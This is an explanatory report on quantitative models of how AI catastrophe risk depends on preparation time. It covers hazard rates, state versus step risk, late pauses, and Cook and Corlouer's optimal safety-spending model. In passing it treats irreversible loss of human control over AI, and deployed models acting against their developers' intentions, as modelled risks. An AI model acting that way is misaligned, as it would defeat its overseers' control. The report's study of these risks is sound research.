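# Formal models of AI catastrophe risk as a function of preparation time

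## What a model of risk and preparation time contains

In the models this report covers, the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe depends on how long the world has to prepare for it. Preparation time is the time until AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe first exists, plus any deliberate delay before anyone deploys it. Most of the models represent preparation as safety research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside the systems, and testing them. Some add rival developers, whose competition can shorten preparation time or waste it. The models draw on the philosophy of existential risk and on economics, where similar equations describe environmental disasters.

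The definition of catastrophe differs between models. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, counts any existential catastrophe that follows the creation of superintelligent AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts by defining it as the immediate death of everyone alive. A probability from one of these models therefore can't directly confirm or refute a probability from another.

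The value of extra preparation time became a practical question in 2026. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Later that month, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development, which means deliberately slowing capability gains. According to Fortune (2026), the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Anyone who drafts or opposes a rule for pacing development needs a view on how much an extra year would reduce the risk.

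No one has observed the outcome these models describe, and McAleese acknowledges that humanity has little evidence to draw on because it has no experience with superintelligent systems. He sets his own starting risk at 50 percent and calls the figure very uncertain. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides either. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. The scenario's central risk figure, 75 percent, comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it as an example. A model of this kind can show which conclusions follow from which judgments and how much a conclusion changes when a judgment does, but it can't supply the judgments.

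### The parts

Every such model needs an arrival date, here written $T$. For McAleese, it is the creation of the first AI that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. For Bostrom, it is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI of broadly human-level ability or beyond, becomes technically deployable. Gan uses a period instead of a single date. His takeoff period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and at full speed it lasts 18 months. The choice matters because an extra year before McAleese's date lets researchers study systems much weaker than the one they fear, while an extra year inside Gan's period gives them more time with systems that already write all the code. There is no reason to expect the two extra years to be equally valuable.

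The arrival date affects risk only if something builds up before it. Usually this is safety knowledge, a stock $S$ that research adds to. Gan measures $S$ by the protection it gives, so adding $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to it halves the danger from a model of given capability developed at a given pace. McAleese uses the calendar year in place of an explicit stock. His version is easier to argue about but harder to connect to a policy, because a year of heavy research counts the same as an idle one.

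A rule then turns the build-up into a probability. In its shortest form the rule is a single function,

$$P = f(S(T)),$$

where $P$ is the probability of catastrophe given arrival at $T$. McAleese uses a straight line in calendar time. Bostrom lets the risk shrink by a proportion of itself each year. Gan goes by a longer route, through the danger in each month.

Because the rule depends on $T$, a risk estimate is hard to interpret without a date. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an AI catastrophe in this century at about 10 percent, allowing for the effort he expected people to make to prevent one. McAleese's 50 percent is his estimate of the risk if superintelligence had appeared in 2022. The two estimates are compatible because the situations differ by decades of preparation.

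Some models add rivals who respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2016 result by Armstrong and colleagues, who showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) separates games in which firms make one permanent decision from games in which they watch each other and adjust. Gan's first paper replaces the rival with a fixed limit on delay. When rivals respond, the modeller can no longer simply set the arrival date, because it results from the players' choices of speed.

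### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate, $\lambda(t)$, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability follows from that:

$$H = \int_0^{T} \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

Gan gives the example of a hazard rate of 1 percent a month that lasts for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 add up to $H = 0.12$, so the formula gives $P = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.113$, or roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within the year. This is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the risk in each month matters only if the world got through the earlier ones. The exponential comes from the same fact. If we divide the period into $n$ short slices, each with risk $H/n$, the chance of getting through all of them is $(1 - H/n)^n$,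 which approaches $e^{-H}$ as the slices shrink.

Hazards from different months or sources can be added together, unlike probabilities. If three companies each create a hazard of 1 percent a month, their combined hazard is 3 percent a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard is $H = 0.36$, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 30 percent.

A probability $P$ converts back to a cumulative hazard of $H = -\ln(1-P)$. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, this is a hazard of 7.7 percent a month.

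The relationship between $H$ and $P$ is also nonlinear, so the apparent benefit of safety work depends on the starting hazard. The table shows the effect of halving the cumulative hazard from different starting points.

| Cumulative hazard | Probability | Probability after halving the hazard | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.12 | 11.3% | 5.8% | 5.5 |
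| 0.69 | 50.0% | 29.3% | 20.7 |
| 1.39 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 3.00 | 95.0% | 77.7% | 17.3 |

Halving the hazard lowers the risk by at most 25 percentage points, and it reaches that maximum only when the starting risk is exactly 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's example figure happens to be 75 percent, so halving the hazard in a model that starts there gives the largest possible drop in points. This matters when comparing its results with those of a model that starts at 10 percent.

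### State risk and step risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a condition, while step risk, which Ord and others call transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Nick Bostrom set out the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits him with it while noting that some mentions are older. Asteroids are the standard example of state risk. A collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk arises when the transition begins, and its total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

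The older use of the step/state distinction treats AI as a step risk, which comes from a single transition, and other dangers as state risks, which accumulate over time. McAleese depicts the creation of superintelligence as a sudden spike of risk against a slowly accumulating background risk from nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Delay then lowers the spike but lengthens exposure to the background. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* report that Bostrom judged the background risk small compared with the step risk, and that Kenzi Amodei objected. No one has seen any sign of alien civilisations, so something may stop most of them from spreading. A runaway AI that colonised space would be visible, so whatever stops them may be a danger that comes before AI. The objection relies on a contested kind of reasoning about observers, but if it is right, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom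 thought.

Gan finds both kinds of risk inside AI development. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it gets more chances the longer people use it, which makes a state risk. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, uses the same split. With $F$ for capability and $\dot F$ for its rate of increase, and leaving aside the protection from safety knowledge, the hazard rate is

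$$\lambda = h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard per month at capability $F$, and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Integrating the second term over time gives $\int k(F)\,dF$, which depends on the range of capability covered but not on how long it takes to cover it.

In the paper's baseline, state and step hazards contribute equally to the 75 percent risk, with a cumulative hazard of about 0.69 each. If every capability level lasts twice as long and the extra months produce no additional safety knowledge, state hazard doubles to 1.39, step hazard stays at 0.69, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent. To bring the risk back to 75 percent, the added research would have to cut the hazard by a third at every level.

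The result depends on the assumption that speed does not make a step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks that going too quickly is riskier late in the process. Part of that added risk may come from lost research time, which the equation can already represent through the stock of knowledge. If haste also makes each training run riskier, for example because nobody has time to examine one model before starting the next, then $k$ should rise with $\dot F$, and slowing down would lower the risk even without any research. Nobody has data that would settle this, so a modeller has to choose whether to include the effect.

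### A later arrival date and a late pause

"More time" can mean that powerful AI arrives later, or that it arrives on schedule and its developers wait before deploying it. Writers often slide from one to the other. Bostrom separates them with the identity

$$T = T_{\text{agi}} + T_{\text{pause}},$$

where $T$ is now the launch date, $T_{\text{agi}}$ is the time until AGI becomes deployable and $T_{\text{pause}}$ is the deliberate delay after that. He suspects that $T_{\text{agi}}$ is hard to shift, since technical difficulty and competitive investment largely fix it, whereas a pause may be a choice that company leaders or policymakers can actually make. He also thinks a small change to the pause plausibly matters more than an equally small change to the arrival date. Before arrival, researchers work on precursors and must guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can probe the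 real system and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks to months, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out.

The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of time late in development, when more capable AIs could help with safety research and governance. Both arguments depend on people being able to safely study, and partly rely on, a system whose safety is in doubt.

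The late pause carries a risk of its own. Gan points out that a pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the powerful model still exists and people are still using it. In an invented example of how the two kinds of extra time can differ, launching on schedule carries a 40 percent risk.

- If arrival slips by a year and ordinary research removes a tenth of the risk, 36 percent remains.
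- If arrival stays put and a one-year pause halves the launch risk to 20 percent, but the system carries a state hazard of 1 percent a month meanwhile, the total is $1 - e^{-0.12} \times 0.8$, about 29 percent.
- If research during the pause is no better than ordinary research, the total is about 43 percent, and launching at once would have been safer.

With these numbers, the pause must lower the launch risk to about 32 percent just to offset the risk of the pause itself. Whether a late year of preparation is better than an early one therefore depends on how much research improves once the real system is available and how dangerous that system is during the pause, and a forecast that AI will arrive later doesn't determine either.

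### Two measures of sensitivity

How much an extra year changes the risk can be expressed in percentage points or as a proportion:

$$\Delta = P(T) - P(T+1), \qquad r = 1 - \frac{P(T+1)}{P(T)}.$$

The points measure $\Delta$ is the number of percentage points by which one more year lowers the risk. The proportional measure $r$ is the share of the remaining risk that the year removes. McAleese estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about 1 percent. He means percentage points, but this is clear only from his other estimate, that going from 50 percent to near zero would take roughly 50 years. If each year instead removed 1 percent of the remaining risk, a 50 percent risk would still be about 30 percent after 50 years.

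The table compares his straight line with a risk that also starts at 50 percent but falls by a tenth of its current value each year, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Years of preparation | Straight line: risk | Next year removes | Constant proportion: risk | Next year removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 point (2%) | 50% | 5.0 points (10%) |
| 10 | 40% | 1 point (2.5%) | 17.4% | 1.7 points (10%) |
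| 20 | 30% | 1 point (3.3%) | 6.1% | 0.6 points (10%) |
| 40 | 10% | 1 point (10%) | 0.7% | 0.07 points (10%) |

Percentage points are the right unit for comparing a year's benefits with its harms, such as the state risk that accumulates during the wait. The proportional measure is better for comparing how productive two models assume research is when they start from different levels of risk. A risk that falls 5 percent a month falls 46 percent over a year, not 60, because each month's reduction applies only to the remaining risk. A proportional fall in cumulative hazard also produces a smaller proportional fall in probability, and the difference grows with the risk. Halving the hazard roughly halves a 2 percent risk but removes only a third of a 75 percent risk.

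## Describing how safety knowledge builds up

Modellers have measured the preparation done before the arrival date as calendar time, as researcher-years, as money, and as a stock of knowledge that grows with research and shrinks as results go out of date. All four measures make a later arrival look safer, but by very different amounts.

Measuring preparation in calendar time, as McAleese and Bostrom both do, involves an unstated guess about how many people will be working on safety in each future year, and how well. Measuring it in researcher-years makes that guess explicit, because the modeller has to state the size of the field and its growth.

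Safety research needs funding, and unspent money earns a return, so a funder who waits can pay for more research in total, at the risk that powerful AI arrives first. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives an early model of this choice, treating all donors to safety research as a single spender. Even with an aggressive forecast of when powerful AI arrives, the optimal spending rate in this model never exceeds 5 percent a year. The model's author says it is not correct but might still be right in the ways that matter.

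A model that treats safety knowledge as a stock can include effects that simpler measures leave out. Results lose value as AI systems change. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for the same result, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. Some steps must also follow others, however many people are available. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists this serial depth among the reasons why the value of work depends on when it is done.

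### Ten years against three

How much more preparation do ten years give than three? Count the first year's work as 1 unit. If the field stays the same size, the answer is 10 units against 3. If it grows 20 percent a year, the totals are

$$\frac{1.2^{10}-1}{0.2} \approx 26.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1.2^{3}-1}{0.2} = 3.64,$$

a ratio of 7.1. If output grows only as the square root of labour, which is one way to represent crowding, each year's output is about 9.5 percent above the last and the ratio falls to 4.7.

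The last column of the table shows the risk these ratios imply, given Gan's baseline risk of 75 percent and the assumption that three years of research halve the cumulative hazard, which lowers the risk to 50 percent. Each further unit of research protects as much as the one before.

| What builds up | Ten years | Three years | Ratio | Risk after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant field | 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 13% |
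| Field growing 20% a year | 26.0 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1% |
| Same growth, square root of labour | 15.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5% |
| Same growth, labour to the power 0.3, 3% of knowledge lost each year | 11.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 10% |
| Constant field, 20% of knowledge lost each year | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 32% |

The seven extra years cut the risk by 18 percentage points in the last row and by 49 in the second. The rows differ only in the description of the research.

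These ratios compare only new work, but an existing field starts with a stock of past work. If the field has always grown 20 percent a year, its past output adds up to 5 units. Including it raises the totals to 31.0 and 8.6 and lowers the ratio from 7.1 to 3.6. Starting the count at zero therefore overstates the relative gain from a later date.

### The size and growth of the field

The growth rate of the safety field is one of the few inputs that people have tried to measure. A tally of staff at some 115 organisations counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical work. An estimate for 2022 put the figures at 300 and 100. Doubling the technical field in three years implies growth of 26 percent a year, while a curve fitted to the tally's figures for 2010 to 2025 gives 21 percent. The curve probably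 understates growth, because the tally assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years.

The tally also misses people. It lists 10 staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but one of the group's researchers put the number at about 18. It also leaves out most academics and company employees whose employers don't describe their work as safety. In March 2026, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate, but it is the same order of magnitude as the tally.

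Counting papers gives a much faster growth rate than counting people. A language model sorted the papers at three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract, and classed 370 as AI safety in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come. If output doubled every year, ten years would produce 146 times as much work as three. That number is too unreliable to use in a model, since part of the rise may be existing researchers turning to a popular subject, and conferences accept far more papers than they used to. But it shows how much a model's results depend on whether the modeller counts people or papers.

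There is also some evidence of crowding. According to an April 2026 review of hiring, research fellowships would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier, while organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise them. This supports giving labour an exponent below one, but it doesn't show whether the exponent should be a half or a third.

Money also doesn't turn into researchers at the same rate everywhere. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (autumn 2026) predicts that a new wave of American philanthropy will allow much more ambitious safety work in the West, and reports that independent safety work in China has almost no funding. It attributes China's shortfall more to the country's rules on philanthropy than to a lack of rich donors or interested graduates.

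### Cook and Corlouer's equations

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put money, knowledge, obsolescence and crowding into one model. They imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence, which means influence over the people who build AGI. Whatever is left earns a return:

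$$\dot M = r(t)\,M - x_R - x_I.$$

$M$ is the funder's capital, $r(t)$ is its growth rate, and $x_R$ and $x_I$ are yearly spending on research and influence. The dot means rate of change.

Research spending feeds a stock $R$, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models under the community's control:

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R}\,R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R R.$$

The exponent $\eta_R$ sets the returns to spending within a year. At 0.3, doubling the budget multiplies the year's new research by $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23. The exponent $\alpha_R$ determines whether past research makes new research easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). If $\lambda_R$ is negative, old results lose value.

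Influence follows the same pattern, with an extra factor for competition:

$$\dot I = x_I^{\eta_I}\,I^{\alpha_I}\,c(t) + \lambda_I I.$$

As the number of AI developers rises and more groups try to sway them, $c(t)$ falls and each dollar buys less influence. The appendix prints the last term with a minus sign. Since Cook guesses a negative value for $\lambda_I$, a minus sign would make influence grow by itself, so he must intend a plus sign.

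The two stocks combine into preparedness, $Z$:

$$Z = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the importance of research relative to influence, and $\rho$ determines how well one stock can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are perfect substitutes, and as $\rho$ becomes very negative the scarcer stock limits preparedness. Cook chose $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.3$ to reflect his view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers. With these values and 20 units of each stock, preparedness is 20. Doubling research alone raises it to about 31, and removing all influence cuts it to under 4.

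Preparedness then sets the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at time $t$:

$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(Z(t)-Z_0)}}.$$

This is an S-curve, one of several possible shapes. It is flat when preparedness is low, steep in the middle and flat again when success is nearly certain. The user supplies the steepness $l$ and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and these two values determine the midpoint $Z_0$.

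Nobody knows the arrival date, so the funder maximises an average over all dates:

$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability density of arrival at $t$, taken from a log-normal curve fitted to two of the user's forecasts. The discount rate $d$ accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Cook and Corlouer also use it, with reservations, for the chance that someone else solves the problem first.

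To find the best schedule they use optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path at once. The central condition is that the last dollar spent on research must be worth as much as a dollar saved:

$$v_R\,\eta_R\,x_R^{\eta_R-1}R^{\alpha_R} = v_M,$$

where $v_R$ and $v_M$ are the values, at that moment, of one more unit of research and one more dollar. A matching condition holds for influence. These equations have no exact solution, so a computer solves them numerically, and Cook and Corlouer warn that it doesn't always find the best schedule.

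### What the equations imply about time

Cook and Corlouer define three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and by the steepness of the curve. Those two numbers determine how much preparedness is needed for an even chance of success. A simplified case shows how the arrival date affects the risk. If only research matters, nothing goes out of date, and the funder spends \$100 million a year, the model adds $100^{0.3} \approx 4$ units of research a year, with money counted in millions.

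| Difficulty | Success if AGI came at once | Steepness | Units needed for an even chance | Risk after 3 years | Risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 22% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 73% | 14% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 93% | 77% |

The extra seven years reduce risk by about 59 percentage points at medium difficulty, compared with 21 in the easy case and 16 in the hard one. The hard problem needs nearly 12 times as much preparedness as the easy one, although their starting chances look fairly close.

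Money is a poor substitute for time under these inputs. To do ten years' research in three, the funder would have to spend about 55 times as much each year, because $(10/3)^{1/0.3} \approx 55$. If output rose with the square root of spending, the factor would be about 11. Whether a funder can make up for a short preparation time therefore depends heavily on the returns exponent $\eta_R$.

### Where the inputs come from

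Cook made the estimates, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook writes that he thought about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five.

| Input | Guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | \$4 billion | \$1 billion to \$15 billion |
| Growth of capital at the start | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of capital eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
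| Returns to research spending, $\eta_R$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending, $\eta_I$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of past research, $\alpha_R$ | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of past influence, $\alpha_I$ | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Change in old research, $\lambda_R$ | −0.03 a year | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Change in old influence, $\lambda_I$ | −0.25 a year | −3 to −0.15 |
| Discount rate, $d$ | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

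Some of these are now outdated. The \$4 billion is a share of the money Cook attributed to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt weeks after the model came out.

Cook's guess for the obsolescence rate is probably too low as well. He estimates that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. He then spreads the loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, his estimate implies a rate between 0.04 and 0.16 a year, which is higher than the 0.03 he chose. Faster obsolescence makes early research less useful by the time AGI arrives.

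### Spending rates and the gain from better timing

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for each difficulty with median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The table gives the optimal average spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital per year. The figures in brackets are the gain in $U$ over a funder who spends a constant 4 percent, split equally between research and influence.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
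|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.85%) | 5–9% (+1.55%) |

The rates are read from charts, and the paper's text gives slightly different figures for the last two hard cases. The paper estimates that actual spending was 3 percent or less at the time and concludes that funders should spend more.

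An earlier arrival date raises the optimal spending rate at every difficulty, because money left unspent when AGI arrives has had no effect on safety. A harder problem raises the optimal rate when the median arrival date is 2030 but lowers it with the later medians. Cook and Corlouer explain this sort of pattern by the S-curve. A funder who can reach the steep part should spend heavily to get there, while one who is stuck on the flat part should spend at a steadier rate.

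They also conclude that someone who expects AGI soon should usually not save for the less likely case that it comes late, even if the early case looks hopeless. Saving makes sense only when the chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply at a level of preparedness reachable within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

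$U$ changes less than proportionally with the endowment. Ten times the money roughly doubles $U$, from 0.32 to 0.67, and a tenth of the money cuts it to 0.09. These figures include the discount, so they are somewhat lower than the probability of success.

The headline range of 5 to 35 percent depends on fixed values for all the inputs. At readers' suggestion, Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from distributions and looked for spending schedules that did well across the draws. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. The best schedule with one change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He calls these results preliminary because he used few samples. The best rates are still higher than what funders spent in 2022, but by a much smaller margin than in the cases with early arrival.

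### Serial and parallel research

Cook and Corlouer use $\alpha_R$ to distinguish two ways research might progress. If research is parallel, progress opens up new questions that more people can work on, so research gets cheaper as it accumulates. If it is serial, the field narrows to a few hard problems that only a few people can solve, so research gets more expensive. They compared $\alpha_R$ values of 0.5 and −0.5 with their default of zero and found that spending should be faster with either value than with the default. The serial result surprised them, and they left it for later work.

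With constant spending, no obsolescence and a negligible starting stock, the equation for $R$ gives a research stock proportional to $t^{1/(1-\alpha_R)}$. The stock therefore grows more than proportionally with preparation time in the parallel case and less than proportionally in the serial case. Ten years give 11.1 times as much research as three in the parallel case, 3.3 times in the default case and 2.2 times in the serial case. Cook's interval for $\alpha_R$ extends down to −1.5, where the ratio is 1.6, and he had no data to narrow it.

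The word "serial" can mislead here. A negative $\alpha_R$ makes later results more expensive, but a funder with enough money can still buy them quickly. If some experiments have to wait for others to finish, no budget can speed up the sequence. The closest these equations come to that limit is a very small $\eta_R$, so someone who believes in long unavoidable sequences should lower it.

### A warning shortly before arrival

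The model can include a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money at the last minute. Cook bases its length on the lead that a cautious developer would have over a less careful one, and guesses six months, with an interval from one month to two years. During the alarm, research grows as

$$\tilde R' = y_R^{\eta_{R,FA}}\,\tilde R^{\alpha_{R,FA}},$$

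where $y_R$ is the constant rate of emergency spending on research. Influence follows a similar equation, and neither stock goes out of date in so short a period.

An alarm that lets the funder spend 10 percent of the capital over six months gives 36 percent more utility ($U$) than no alarm. If the funder can spend 20 percent over one year, the gain is 56 percent. The alarm also raises the optimal rate of spending before it sounds. Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should learn to recognise when AGI is close and plan for that period.

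These gains depend heavily on guesses about emergency research. Cook sets $\eta_{R,FA}$ at 0.05 because he expects the returns to be very low. At that value, spending \$300 million a year produces only 1.33 times as much research as \$1 million a year, so nearly all the benefit comes from having an alarm period rather than from the money saved for it. Other models give late research a larger role, particularly if AI systems can do some of it.

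### Caveats and criticism

A critic who had studied the same question as a game between funders thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the entire safety budget and whose choices don't affect AI developers. He or she argued that anyone who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, which quickly makes the problem intractable. Cook replied that funders worried about AI risk share a goal, so it is reasonable to treat them as one, and that he doubted the funders' work changed developers' behaviour much.

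The same critic found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. One concerns the unit of money. A lower exponent should mean worse returns, and for \$500 million it does if money is counted in millions: $500^{0.3}$ is 6.5 and $500^{0.05}$ is 1.4. If money is counted in billions, $0.5^{0.3}$ is 0.81 and $0.5^{0.05}$ is 0.97, so the lower exponent produces more. Cook answered that his main results include no spending after the alarm, and that counting in millions avoids the reversal. He planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a separate multiplier. The problem therefore doesn't affect the spending table, but the 36 and 56 percent gains still depend on the choice of unit.

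Another reader argued that something in the model had to be wrong, because lowering the standard for grants far enough to spend at these rates would clearly be a terrible idea. In the equations, extra spending always adds a little safety, but in practice good projects may run out, or lavish spending may damage the funders' reputation. Cook and Corlouer partly concede this, noting that they hold returns constant over time even though a shortage of good projects and of people to assess them seemed to be limiting funders in 2022.

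They also acknowledge that the AGI arrival date in the model doesn't respond to spending, even though influence might delay AGI, and that capabilities don't affect the cost of safety research. The full model has around 40 inputs for the user to set.

They consider the omission of outside research the biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects a late arrival. The stock $R$ grows only when the funder pays for it. Adding a term for research that happens anyway would fix the equation, but the funder's schedule hardly matters if that term is large, as it probably now is. Of the 954 safety papers with available full text from the 2026 conferences, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. Such links are easy to miss, so the true number is somewhat higher. Even so, a model of preparation time that counts only philanthropic money now leaves out much of the research.

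## Choosing how knowledge lowers the probability of catastrophe

Cook and Corlouer use an S-curve to convert preparedness into a probability of success. Other modellers use a straight line, an exponential, a curve that levels off above zero, or a logarithm. Nobody has data that would show which shape is right, and most modellers defend their choice in a few sentences. The choice makes little difference to the risk estimate for a delay of a few months, but for a two-year delay it can change the estimate by more than 25 percentage points.

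We can fit several forms to the same two judgments. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with no extra preparation time and 40 percent with 12 extra months, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. We also assume that research adds the same amount of safety knowledge every month and that waiting creates no danger of its own. In the formulas below, $t$ is the number of extra months and $P_0$ is the starting risk of 75 percent.

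### A straight line

The simplest form removes the same number of percentage points every month:

$$P(t) = P_0 - bt.$$

The two judgments are 35 percentage points and 12 months apart, so the risk falls by $b = 35/12 \approx 2.92$ points a month. After 24 months the risk is $75 - 70 = 5$ percent. It reaches zero after 25.7 months, and at 36 months the formula gives −30 percent.

McAleese uses a linear decline over a much longer period, with the risk starting at 50 percent for 2022 and falling by one percentage point a year. He guesses that the risk would be 90 percent or more if nobody had done any safety work. He keeps the rate constant because he expects three effects to roughly cancel out. Progress slows as the easy problems run out and speeds up as the number of researchers grows. Research also becomes more relevant as the arrival date gets closer, because researchers can be more confident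 that they are studying the right kind of system.

A reader who had assessed the work as a course project said he would be very surprised if lowering the risk from 50 to 49 percent took about as long as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent, even with more researchers, unless their number grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

He also argues that progress will be linear on average even if it is uneven from year to year. But any curve that falls from 50 percent to almost nothing in 50 years averages about one percentage point a year, even if most of the fall comes in the first decade. Someone deciding whether to wait another year needs to know how much the risk would fall in that year, which the average doesn't show.

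The line is still a reasonable approximation over a short period, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval. It also suits McAleese's purpose fairly well, because he compares AI risk with dangers that differ from it by several orders of magnitude and needs the yearly gain only to within a factor of ten.

### Exponential decay of the probability

Bostrom lets research remove the same share of the remaining risk in every period:

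$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{-rt}, \qquad r = -\ln(1-g),$$

where $g$ is the share removed in one unit of time. In the example, the first year leaves $40/75$, or 53.3 percent, of the original risk. This means $g$ is 46.7 percent a year, or 5.1 percent a month. The second year leaves 53.3 percent of 40, which is 21.3 percent, and the third leaves 11.4 percent.

An exponential decline in risk would be the right shape if a catastrophe could happen in many different ways and researchers closed off the same fraction of the remaining ways each month. The risk never reaches zero, and a single number describes the speed of progress.

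The rate doesn't have to stay constant. Bostrom expects the fastest progress soon after the real system becomes available, so in his longer models he gives each stage its own rate and adds up the effects:

$$P(t) = P_0 \exp\Big(-\sum_k r_k\,\Delta t_k\Big),$$

where $\Delta t_k$ is the time spent in stage $k$. For example, three months at an annual rate of 70 percent followed by nine months at 40 percent would leave $0.3^{0.25} \times 0.6^{0.75} \approx 0.50$ of the original risk. The first three months would remove 26 percent of the risk, which is just over half of the whole year's reduction.

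Exponential decay is least convincing when the starting risk is very high. A single halving would cut a 99 percent risk of catastrophe to 49.5 percent. But someone who starts at 99 percent usually believes that many separate things would have to go right, and removing half the ways to fail would still leave many others.

### Knowledge that scales the hazard

Gan applies safety knowledge to the hazard and works out the probability afterwards. If all the extra research happens before the dangerous period begins, his equations reduce to

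$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-H_0\,e^{-S}\right),$$

where $H_0$ is the cumulative hazard with no extra research and $S$ is the safety knowledge that the research has added. To fit this form, convert both judgments to cumulative hazards:

$$H_0 = -\ln(1-0.75) = 1.386, \qquad H_{12} = -\ln(1-0.40) = 0.511.$$

The first year therefore leaves $0.511/1.386$, or 36.8 percent, of the hazard. Another year at the same rate leaves a hazard of $0.511 \times 0.368 = 0.188$, which corresponds to a probability of $1 - e^{-0.188} = 17.2$ percent. After 36 months the hazard is 0.069 and the probability is 6.7 percent.

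The fit implies that $S$ grows by 0.083 a month. Gan's value is 0.086 because the lab in his model keeps its existing system during the pause. This adds a little state risk, so $S$ has to grow slightly faster to bring the total risk down to 40 percent.

The main argument for this form is that hazards add up, so a modeller can let the same knowledge reduce the danger from every company and from both state and step risk. The probability also always stays between 0 and 1. At high starting risks, the form is more plausible than exponential decay, since halving the hazard lowers a 99 percent risk only to 90 percent. The risk falls fastest per unit of knowledge when the cumulative hazard is 1, which corresponds to a risk of 63 percent.

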